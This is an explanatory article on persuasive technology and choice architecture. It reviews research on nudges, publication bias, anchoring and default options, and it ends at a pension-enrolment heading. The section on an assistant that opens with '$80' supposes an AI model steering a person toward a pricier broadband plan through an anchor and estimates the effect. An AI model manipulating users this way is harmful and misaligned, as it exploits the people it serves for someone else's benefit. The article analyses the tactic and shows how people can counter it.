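# Anchoring, defaults, decoys, reference points and cherry-picking in persuasive technology and AI

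## How presentation can change a choice

Persuasive technology is technology designed to change what people think or do. The term comes from B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford University, whose book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) treated computers as tools of persuasion. Examples include a fitness app that displays a streak of active days and a shop website that shows a crossed-out price beside the current one. Fogg used the term only for planned persuasion and excluded coercion and deception.

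Much persuasive technology works through choice architecture, which is the way someone presents options, including their order, number, wording and preselection. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008). They use "nudge" to mean a change in choice architecture that makes people more likely to choose one option, without removing any options or significantly changing the financial incentives. Designers cannot avoid choice architecture, because a menu, for example, has to list some dish first. Steering means moving a person's choice towards an option that someone else has picked. The word does not imply wrongdoing, and whether a given case is manipulation is a separate question.

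### Two broadband plans

The discussion uses an invented example throughout. A person who has just moved house asks for help choosing between two broadband plans. Basic delivers 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and costs $30 a month. Fast delivers 300 Mbps and costs $50.

Whoever helps a person choose a plan can make them more likely to pick Fast in at least five ways. An anchor is a number that the person sees before making a judgment. Someone who has just seen a $90 business plan, for example, may think $50 is a fair price. A default is the option that the person gets by doing nothing, such as Fast with its box already ticked. A decoy is an added option that is worse in every respect than one existing option but not the other. For example, a third plan with 250 Mbps for $55 is slower and more expensive than Fast, but faster than Basic. A reference point is the baseline from which the person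 judges a gain or a loss, so Basic can appear as $20 saved or as 200 Mbps given up. Cherry-picking means presenting only the true facts that favour one plan.

The helper may be a friend, a comparison website or a language model. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn patterns from a very large body of text and produce new text piece by piece. A language model works as an assistant when it advises and the person chooses, and as an agent when it picks the plan or signs the contract on the person's behalf. A person who uses an agent may never see the options.

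### The assumption that these effects test

Under standard economic theory, most of these shifts should not happen. In the rational-agent model, as Mertens, Herberz and colleagues summarise it in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021), people act on "known and consistent preferences" and pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is its value to them after weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Utility depends on the speed, price and contract length, regardless of which box is already ticked.

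Write c(S, f) for the option that a person chooses from a set S when somebody presents that set in manner f. The model then requires

c(S, f₁) = c(S, f₂)

for any two presentations f₁ and f₂ of the same set. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in an article of 1986, called this requirement invariance. If a person would take Basic from a plain list and Fast from the same list with Fast preselected, the two choices cannot both express one settled preference between the plans.

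Decoys need another assumption, because adding a third plan changes S itself. The theory requires that adding an option the person doesn't want should not reverse their choice between the existing options. Someone who prefers Basic to Fast may switch to a third plan if it is better, but adding a plan that is worse than Fast gives them no reason to switch to Fast.

A person may reason well and still choose differently when the same options are presented differently. Someone who knows little about broadband may take the ticked box as the provider's advice, and so gain information from it. Many people also have no settled preference. Mertens and colleagues describe an alternative model in which people with limited time and attention form their preferences on the spot, using whatever cues are available.

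Cherry-picking differs from the other techniques because it changes the information a person receives and not only its presentation. Fast costs about 17 cents per megabit of speed and Basic costs 30 cents, but Fast also costs $240 more a year. A helper who mentions only the price per megabit is telling the truth and will sell more Fast plans. A consistent chooser could respond in the same way without violating invariance, which doesn't require choices to stay the same when the information changes. If the person makes an error, it happens before the choice, when they treat selected evidence as if it were a fair sample. This is called selection neglect. A neutral layout can undo the effect of a ticked box, but it doesn't correct cherry-picking because the omitted fact is still missing.

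### How researchers measure a shift

A person can see the same two plans for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to different presentations and compare the groups. With enough people, random assignment evens out differences in income, household size and taste, so a difference in what the groups choose most likely comes from the presentation.

Suppose 40% of people choose Fast from a plain list, and 50% choose it when it is preselected. Preselection raises the share by 10 percentage points, which is a 25% increase over the original 40%. A company that wants to impress its clients would quote the 25% figure.

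For outcomes on a scale, such as the highest monthly price a person would pay, studies usually report an effect size called d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). If the averages are $44 and $40 and the standard deviation is $10, d is 0.4. When scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that the average member of the treated group scores higher than about 67% of the comparison group. A related measure, g, corrects for small samples; with 20 participants in total, it is about 4% lower than d.

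Researchers also convert yes-or-no outcomes into d so that they can pool different studies, but the result can be misleading because equal changes in percentage points can give very different values of d. Under the usual conversion from odds, a rise from 40% to 50% gives a d of about 0.22, while a rise from 2% to 12% gives about 1.05. An unusual spread of scores also distorts d. In one cafeteria experiment, customers who received larger portions of pasta ate more of it, with a d of 3.08. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that customers who cleared their plates all got the same maximum score, which narrowed the spread. Calories for the whole meal, from the same experiment, give a d of about 0.80.

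Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers can try several outcomes or subgroups and report whichever one showed an effect. The setting also matters. Laboratory and online experiments give researchers close control, but participants often choose between plans they will never pay for. Field experiments observe real customers, who are busy and distracted. Mertens and colleagues found no difference in effect size between these kinds of experiment, but this is less reassuring because the published record is incomplete.

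### Why averages mislead: the dispute over nudges

Null results are published less often than significant ones, which inflates the average effect in published studies. This is called publication bias. For example, a nudge might truly move choices by 2 percentage points, and many research teams might each test it on two groups of 200 people, with a starting rate near 50%. In each study, a difference must be about 10 points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results in the expected direction, every published study will show roughly five times the true effect or more, even if no team is dishonest.

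This problem is central to the dispute over nudges in general. Mertens and colleagues statistically pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that choice architecture works across many kinds of behaviour. Their corrected version covers 447 effects from 212 publications and gives an average effect size of d = 0.43. The figure of 0.45, which is still cited, comes from the first version. *How effective is nudging? #3*, on erikgahner.dk, describes how the team later updated 50 effect sizes and removed a few from a retracted study. In the first version, the effects of individual nudges ranged from −0.48 to 1.39, and Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of interventions would backfire. They also reported moderate publication bias but did not adjust the average for it.

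Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. Their method fits many statistical models of how results might go missing and gives most weight to the models that predict the observed data best. The method could not group results from the same study, so they ran it once on all results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

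| Kind of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction, all results | After correction, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (labels, comparisons with neighbours) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (defaults, range of options) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (reminders, commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread. For information nudges, the data favour an average effect of zero by about 34 to 1. For all nudges together, the data support an average effect and no average effect almost equally, and with the most precise results they favour a real effect by about 3 to 1. The data are also inconclusive for structure nudges, which include defaults and changes to the range of options. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within nearly every category, and they acknowledge that some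 nudges may work even where the average effect is zero.

Replication Index takes that last point further. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, yet the corrected models place the average near zero. They can do so only by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their centre, which implies that many harmful nudges went unreported. If most nudges instead have a small effect and a few have a large one, far fewer unreported failures are needed to explain the published pattern. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects in such models average between 0.26 and 0.44. The argument about symmetry is sound, but those averages are weaker support than they appear, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average and a designer does not know in advance which half a new nudge will fall into.

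Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Meaningless Means #1*, for which they read the studies at the extremes of the Mertens data. The largest effect among food nudges comes from the pasta experiment, but Barbara Rolls, who wrote that study, replied that it involved no nudging. The lowest, −0.24, comes from a menu that moved vegetarian dishes into a separate section. The researchers had expected this to put diners off, so the negative effect matched their prediction. For bedtime reminders by text message, the meta-analysis included a d of 1.18 from 20 White adolescents but omitted the null result for the full sample of 46. Correcting for missing studies cannot make an average of such different things meaningful, and Simmons and colleagues reject both the original estimate of 0.43 and the corrected estimate of zero.

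Larger syntheses have not settled the matter, because the estimated effect depends heavily on how publication bias is corrected, and the data alone cannot determine which method to use. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and found a d of 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29, and another, which adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, gave 0.004. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives and training as well as nudges, and its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

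Researchers can avoid the effects of selective publication by using complete trial records. Some governments run nudge units, teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders on the public. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial that two of the largest American units had run, published or not, and analysed 126 trials with 23 million participants. They compared these with nudge trials from academic journals. The average nudge in the journals raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the comparison groups. The average in the units' records was 1.4 points, an 8.0% increase. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

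The journal average has since come down a little. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) found that the three largest effects all came from one Swedish supermarket study of organic bananas, which had no randomly assigned comparison group. DellaVigna and Linos checked further and put the journal average at 6.4 points without the problematic studies. They replied that this is still far above 1.4.

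An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small but real, so if a million people receive a letter, 14,000 more of them act. It is also the better guide to what a typical reminder or reworded letter achieves outside academic journals. However, it is of little use for estimating the effect of preselecting the Fast plan, because an average over many different nudges does not show how strong any one of them is.

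## Anchoring by a first number

In anchoring, a person's numerical judgment shifts towards a number they considered beforehand. In the standard experiment, a researcher asks people whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then asks them to estimate the quantity. People given a high anchor make higher estimates than people given a low one.

Moving towards a number is often sensible. Someone who hears that similar flats nearby rent for $1,500 has learned something about rents and should revise their estimate. A simple description treats the estimate E as a weighted average of the number A and the estimate P that the person would have given without it:

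E = (1 − w)P + wA

The weight w ranges from 0, where the number has no influence, to 1, where the person repeats it. The right value of w depends on how informative the number is about the answer. For a random number it is 0, so researchers who want to show that anchoring is an error use dice, wheels and identity numbers. If the number is informative, anchoring is an error only to the extent that people give it too much weight, which is much harder to show.

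### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10, and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

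The anchoring index turns such a result into a single number:

index = (high-anchor estimate − low-anchor estimate) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If people are randomly assigned to anchors, P is about the same in both groups and cancels in the subtraction, so the index estimates w. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36, which means the anchor received over a third of the weight even though everyone had watched the wheel produce it.

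The index can understate the effect of an absurd anchor. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* opens with questions such as whether the average college textbook costs more or less than $7,128.53. If people estimated $70 after a question that mentioned $50, and $140 after this one, their estimates would have doubled, but the index would be only 0.01 because the anchors are so far apart. Most syntheses of the research therefore report d, g or a correlation.

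People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. Students had time for only a few multiplications and apparently extrapolated from the subtotal they had reached, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

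### Prices and "coherent arbitrariness"

An arbitrary number can also change what people will pay for something in front of them, which is more surprising than its effect on guesses about an unfamiliar fact, such as one about the United Nations. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. The price was drawn at random, and the student bought the product only if the price was below their stated maximum, so students did best by answering honestly.

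Students with higher digits offered more for every product. The table gives the average offers for two computer accessories, with the students divided into five groups by their digits. The last column is the difference between the two averages.

| Social security digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard | Extra for the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $7.45 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $15.00 |
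| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $15.82 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $13.37 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $29.46 |

More than 95% of the students nevertheless valued the keyboard above the trackball. The level of the valuations is arbitrary, but each person's valuations are consistent with one another, so they look as if they came from settled preferences. The article takes its title from this combination.

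Ariely and colleagues then tested an experience with no market price. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone and asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another whether they would for 50 cents. Afterwards people named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of various lengths. The averages were about 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, an anchoring index of roughly 0.5. A group that saw no anchor asked for 44 cents, so the high anchor shifted answers more than the low one did. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though everyone now knew what the tone was like.

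Competition did not remove the gap either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid for listening. Bids within each group converged, but around that group's own arbitrary level. The average payment per tone was 8 cents in groups that started from 10 cents and 59 cents in groups that started from a dollar.

These were small experiments at one university, and later results have been weaker. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a replication by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who used the same procedure and found very weak effects for common market goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) write in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that classic estimation tasks replicate well, but studies of what people will pay give inconsistent results.

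### Four explanations

Researchers agree far more about whether anchoring exists than about what causes it. The cause matters because each explanation implies a different remedy.

**Insufficient adjustment.** Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps. Later versions add that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks a fair price for the Fast plan is between $40 and $60 would come down to about $60 from an anchor of $90, or go up to about $40 from an anchor of $20. If this is right, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor because they take fewer steps. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they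 still expect some kind of adjustment model to succeed.

The theory of **selective accessibility** holds that an anchor biases people's estimates through the comparison they make first. A person who considers whether a house could be worth $750,000 looks for reasons why it might be, and notices the large garden and the oak floors. Those features are then easy to recall when estimating the price, so a high figure seems right. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* describes the experiment by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler (1997) behind the theory, in which people judged targets such as the height of the Brandenburg Gate. The anchor had the most effect when the comparison and the estimate concerned the same dimension. A number about height brings to mind facts about height, which are of little use for judging width. But Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they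 failed to replicate a key result of the theory.

**Distortion of the response scale.** An anchor may change the number a person uses to express their view of an object without changing the view itself. After someone has thought about $90, $50 sounds small, so they choose a larger figure to convey the same moderate liking. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues note in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021) that supporters of this theory can cite many experiments in which anchors changed people's answers but apparently not their beliefs. Consistent with the theory, Ariely and colleagues found in one of the experiments with unpleasant tones that anchors changed the payment people demanded but not where they ranked the tone in a list of annoyances. Anchoring also disappeared in the two studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues that replaced the usual numerical answer with a visual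 scale or a choice between two options. However, Bahník published an article in 2021 titled *Anchoring without scale distortion*. Even if an anchor changes only the number, it can still make people spend more, since a person who states a higher number in a shop pays it.

**Reading the number as a hint.** Participants may assume that a researcher would not mention a number without a reason. This would make anchoring a reasonable response to a misleading situation, and it explains why relevant anchors have larger effects than random ones. It does not explain why random anchors work at all when people have seen where they came from. Ariely and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by giving 44 people three different sounds, each with its own anchor, in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents or the reverse. By the last sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so the order should not have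 mattered if people were treating them as evidence. Yet those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, which means the first anchor had more influence than the latest one, even though it belonged to a different sound.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* provides the broadest comparison of these theories. This preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants tested many suspected influences on anchoring together. Its results fit selective accessibility less well than they fit adjustment and "noise" accounts, in which a number more strongly influences people who have only a vague idea of the answer. One reason is that cognitive load, meaning a mental task that competes for attention, made anchoring stronger, which would be expected if adjusting takes effort. That finding is hard to reconcile with the null results for time pressure,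 and a 2022 set of replications by Röseler and others had found no effect of cognitive load. Several processes may well produce the same pattern, with the mix depending on the task.

### How large the effect is

The largest synthesis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects. The 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one average g = 0.825. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The estimate stays large after correction for extensive publication bias, unlike the average for nudges in general. Anchoring is among the better-supported effects of presentation, at least for the standard task.

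Effects varied greatly around the average. They were smaller or absent when the anchor was random, when it concerned a different dimension from the question, and when people merely saw it in passing. Claims about this last kind, called incidental anchoring, have held up poorly. In *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş (2014) asked people what they would pay for a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97, and reported that such numbers affect willingness to pay. Shanks and colleagues (2020) tested this again and found no significant effect, although standard anchors worked well in the same research. They concluded that people have to think about the number explicitly for it to act as an anchor.

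For prices, the best summary is by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), who combined 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated value was 0.27, which corresponds very roughly to a d of 0.55. Early studies had reported stronger effects than later ones. The kind of anchor made a clear difference:

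| Anchor | Average correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Openly random | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Relevant to the product, such as a price someone else paid | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The strongest anchors are thus those a sensible person would take some notice of. The figure for relevant anchors is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of error, because part of it probably reflects learning. The distinction between error and learning doesn't matter to someone who wants to influence a customer, for whom the practical lesson is to pick a plausible number.

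The values people state in an experiment may still overstate what happens when they buy. *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* examined residents' willingness to buy equipment for managing water runoff. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated that work and estimated an anchoring effect of 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%. The interval excludes an effect as large as the original one and includes zero.

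### Courtrooms and first offers

Courts are an obvious place to look for anchoring because judges and jurors often have to turn a sense of seriousness into a number with little guidance. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average d was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. Much of this gap would arise even if anchors were equally strong in both sets, because comparing a high anchor with a low one produces a larger difference than comparing either with no anchor. The same caution applies to the 0.825 from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*.

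The anchors in these legal studies include the sum a claimant demands, a statutory cap on damages and an award from a television court show. A claimant's demand may be evidence about the harm, so a court that moves towards it isn't necessarily wrong. Yet in one experiment that Bystranowski and colleagues describe, a higher demand raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was. In research on criminal sentencing, participants moved towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random. Bystranowski and colleagues found some signs of publication bias and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise or the relevance of the number changes the anchoring effect.

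In a negotiation, the first offer is an anchor that one side chooses deliberately. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 374 effects from 90 studies. Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who waited (g = 0.42). Ambitious first offers led to better agreements than moderate ones (g = 1.14), and the size of the first offer correlated with the final price at 0.62.

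These figures make an ambitious offer look better than it is because they cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious offers also led to fewer deals (g = −0.42) and left the other side feeling worse about the negotiation (g = −0.40). If a moderate offer earns a seller $100 in 90% of negotiations and an ambitious one earns $115 in 75%, the ambitious offer earns more per sale but averages about $86 per negotiation, against $90 for the moderate one. A first offer can also be too low. If a seller underestimates what the buyer would have paid, the offer pulls the price down.

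Besides anchoring, a first offer can signal confidence, reveal priorities or cause offence. Petrowsky and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people to separate these effects. Selective accessibility explained the effect on counteroffers, and anger explained the failed deals and the bad feeling. These results are more favourable to selective accessibility than the metastudy's, though the analysis of what people thought and felt between the offer and the reply rests partly on correlations. Both the good and bad effects of first offers were smaller in negotiations with more issues.

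### What weakens an anchor

Financial incentives seem to do little to reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links incentives to smaller effects, but it compares experiments that also differ in other ways. The metastudy tested incentives within one experiment and found little or no influence. An earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, compares the two analyses, which disagree about incentives. Li and colleagues also found no discernible effect of incentives on price judgments. In the metastudy, the precision of the anchor hardly mattered, and neither did a page break between the anchor and the estimate.

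Debiasing, or intervening to counter the error, reduced anchoring in both the meta-analysis and the metastudy, though neither result implies that it removes the effect. The best-known method is to consider the opposite. For example, a person who has just heard a high price lists reasons why it might be too high. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that this offsets anchoring, as selective accessibility would predict. Only warning people in advance seems less useful, since the 2022 replications by Röseler and others found that it made no difference.

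Anchoring was also weaker in the metastudy when the number was less informative about the answer, and among people who felt they knew more about the subject. Explaining where a number came from may therefore weaken anchoring if the explanation shows that the number is irrelevant. It could strengthen anchoring if it makes a doubtful number seem authoritative.

### Why nobody can yet pick out the susceptible

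A seller with data on individual customers might want to show high opening numbers only to the people most swayed by them. Psychologists have tried for years to identify such people by correlating susceptibility to anchoring with intelligence, narcissism and other traits, but their findings conflict. To find out why, Röseler, Weber and colleagues gathered more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (2024). They concluded that most tasks measure susceptibility with very low reliability, so a person who seems easily swayed on some questions may not seem so on others. In the few cases where reliability was acceptable, they doubted that the scores measured susceptibility at all.

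One person's susceptibility to anchoring is hard to measure, partly because a single answer does not show how far the person moved. Someone who sees a 65 on the wheel and answers 45 may have moved up from 25, or may have believed 45 all along. A score based on that answer mixes susceptibility with prior knowledge. Comparing large groups avoids this problem, so an effect can be clear in a group yet almost impossible to detect in an individual.

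Low reliability makes it hard to identify susceptible customers. Suppose a susceptibility score has a reliability of 0.2, where 1 means no measurement error. If a customer scores 10 points above average, the best guess is that their true score is only 2 points above average, so a seller who targets high scorers is selecting mostly on measurement error. Low reliability also makes correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If susceptibility truly correlated at 0.5 with a trait that a questionnaire measures with a reliability of 0.8, researchers would see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2.

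People may still differ consistently in how susceptible they are to anchoring, and a company that watched the same customer make hundreds of purchases might measure those differences better than a short laboratory task does. For now, little evidence supports claims that a system can identify "anchorable" personalities. Targeting by situation is more feasible. A seller could show a high opening number only to people who seem to know little about the product or who are distracted, and could test different numbers on large groups without measuring anyone's susceptibility.

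### An assistant that opens with $80

Suppose the person choosing a broadband plan asks an assistant for help, and the assistant begins, "Many homes pay $80." The person then looks at Basic for $30 and Fast for $50. The remark meets most of the conditions for a strong anchor, because it concerns monthly prices, sounds relevant, and comes before the person has put a value on either plan. It would have its full effect only if the person also thought about it, for instance because the assistant then asked whether they expected to pay more or less than $80.

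The price studies allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the highest price people would pay for Fast has a standard deviation of $10, and customers who first hear a low figure would pay at most $45 on average, about 31% of them would accept a price of $50. With a d of 0.55, hearing a high figure first instead would raise the average by $5.50 and the share to about 52%. The average effect for relevant anchors would raise the average price by about $9. The gain would be smaller compared with an assistant that mentions no figure, and the field replication by Li, Weigel and colleagues is a reason to expect a smaller effect on real purchases.

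An anchor can raise how much a person values both plans without changing which one they prefer. In the experiment with social security numbers, almost everyone ranked the two accessories in the same order, whatever their digits. But the extra amount people would pay for the better one rose from about $7 in the group with the lowest numbers to $29 in the group with the highest. Fast costs $20 more than Basic, so if broadband works the same way, a high opening number could lead some people to pay the extra $20 when they would otherwise have refused.

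Whether the person has made a mistake depends on what the $80 refers to. If it is the usual price of a comparable plan in the area, they have learned that Fast is cheap, and choosing it may be reasonable. If it comes from homes that also pay for television and a phone line, the statement is true but mostly irrelevant to this choice. The person can ask what the figure covers and think of reasons it might not apply to them. They can also decide on a maximum price before asking for advice. The experiment with three sounds suggests that an early valuation persists even when people see other numbers later, though its participants did not choose their own starting points.

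## Default options

If a broadband order form has the Fast option ticked by default, a customer who presses "continue" without changing it buys Fast. People who do nothing stay out of an opt-in scheme but are included in an opt-out one.

A default leaves the alternatives open, unlike a mandate, such as a landlord's rule that allows only the Fast plan in the building. A default also differs from a recommendation, which has no effect until the customer acts on it. If a form says "we suggest Fast" beside two empty boxes and the customer ticks neither, the customer has not bought a plan. Under required active choice, no box is ticked in advance and the customer cannot continue without picking a plan.

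A default becomes more like a mandate as opting out gets harder. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, give the example of organ donation in Chile. Chileans could once opt out by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card. Donation later remained the default, but opting out required a notarised statement.

### Why people stay with a default

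Psychologists usually explain default effects by effort, implied endorsement and endowment. More than one can operate at once, and each implies different conditions under which a default will fail.

Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. The effort can be physical, such as filling in a form, or mental, such as comparing contracts or thinking about one's own death. If effort is the main reason people keep defaults, a default should have little influence when switching takes one click and the person has to think about the question anyway.

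People may also read a default as advice from whoever set it. A new employee may assume the company chose a sensible pension contribution. A default should stop working as advice when people distrust its source, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research by David Tannenbaum and others in which this happened. Distrust can even reverse the effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) lists a study of consumer products in which sceptical shoppers moved away from the preselected settings.

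Endowment is the sense of already having the default option. A customer who sees the Fast plan ticked may feel that switching to Basic means giving up 200 Mbps, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The effect should be weak if the default doesn't feel like what the customer already has, for example because they have used a slower plan for years.

A simple inequality combines the three. Let D be the value a person places on the default and A the value of the alternative. The person switches only if

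A − D > k + r + l

where k is the cost of switching, r is the weight given to the implied advice, and l is the extra weight given to what the person would lose. Suppose a customer thinks Basic is better than Fast by $30 over a year. If a phone call to switch is worth $10 of bother, the implied advice $15 and the sense of loss $10, the total is $35 and the customer keeps Fast. Replacing the call with a free click lowers the total to $25, and the customer switches. Learning that the provider preselects its most profitable plan could make r negative, which would push the customer towards Basic. The inequality also shows why defaults mostly move people with weak preferences. It leaves out people who never compare the options at all, and they keep the default however much better the alternative is.

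### Agreeing to be an organ donor

The best-known evidence comes from an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. One group learned that residents were donors unless they opted out, another that residents were not donors unless they opted in, and a third had to choose with no default. As White and colleagues recount, 82% agreed to donate under opt-out, 79% with no default and 42% under opt-in. Participants could change the default with a click, so physical effort explains little of the gap.

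Compared with a neutral question that had no default, opt-out raised agreement by only 3 percentage points, while opt-in lowered it by 37. This suggests that the opt-in default kept willing donors from agreeing, and that requiring an answer would recover nearly all of them. However, the groups were small, with about 61 people under opt-out and 46 in the neutral group, so the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from roughly −12 to 18 points.

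California, New York and other American states acted on the result by replacing the opt-in box on their driving licence forms with a question that could be answered "yes" or "no", or "yes" or "skip". Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, tested whether this works when the decision is real. They connected their experiment to the Massachusetts donor registry, so participants who agreed to donate became registered donors. Of 1,043 participants, 377 were unregistered at the start. About 27% of these signed up, but the yes/no question did no better than the opt-in box. The estimated difference was 4 percentage points in favour of opt-in, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Registration data from California, New York and Hawaii also showed no overall effect from changing the forms.

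These results undermine the inference that required choice recovers willing donors, and they cast doubt on the neutral result from 2003. People who answer an imaginary question can give the admirable answer without giving anything up, which may have inflated the 79%. The unregistered participants in Massachusetts had also passed up earlier chances to register, so many of them may have been harder to persuade than someone facing the question for the first time. Kessler and Roth could not test the opt-out result, because American law requires an affirmative statement before a person joins the registry.

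### From consent to transplants

*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) describes figures that Johnson and Goldstein collected from 11 European countries. Consent to organ donation averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries. But the opt-in figure counts people who registered, while the opt-out figure counts everyone who did not object, including people who have never heard of the rule.

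Far fewer people become donors than consent. Kessler and Roth estimate that about 1.5% of American deaths allow organ donation. Hospitals also need trained staff and a system for matching organs to patients, and in many opt-out countries doctors still ask the family for permission. When Johnson and Goldstein compared actual donors, adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. This is a 16% difference in donors, compared with a more than sixfold difference in recorded consent.

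Researchers dispute whether even that difference comes from the default. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies of change over time. They concluded that rates of consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out, though the default is one of many factors. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of the default's effect, because a country that adopts opt-out may also have better hospitals or different attitudes to death.

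Dallacker and colleagues followed five countries before and after they switched to opt-out organ donation: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall relative to that trend, with a credible interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise, and donations did not grow faster afterwards. The estimate covers only five countries and assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but it makes a large average benefit unlikely.

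*Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2024) compared seven countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2019 with 26 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 2.79 per million, or 18%, which is well outside Dallacker and colleagues' interval. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 3.56 per million. The net change was −0.78 per million, with an interval from −4.53 to 2.98, so the total number of donors may have risen or fallen.

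In a survey and an experiment, Güntürkün and colleagues found that people under an opt-out rule were more likely to believe that enough organs were available, which may be one reason for the fall in living donors. In a later version of the analysis, with data up to 2023, the rise in deceased donors was no longer statistically significant. The University of Nottingham's *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025) describes that version, which covers 24 countries, and still reports that opt-out may not improve the overall supply of organs. A default can thus change nearly everyone's registered status without a matching change in how many organs are available.

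### Pension enrolment

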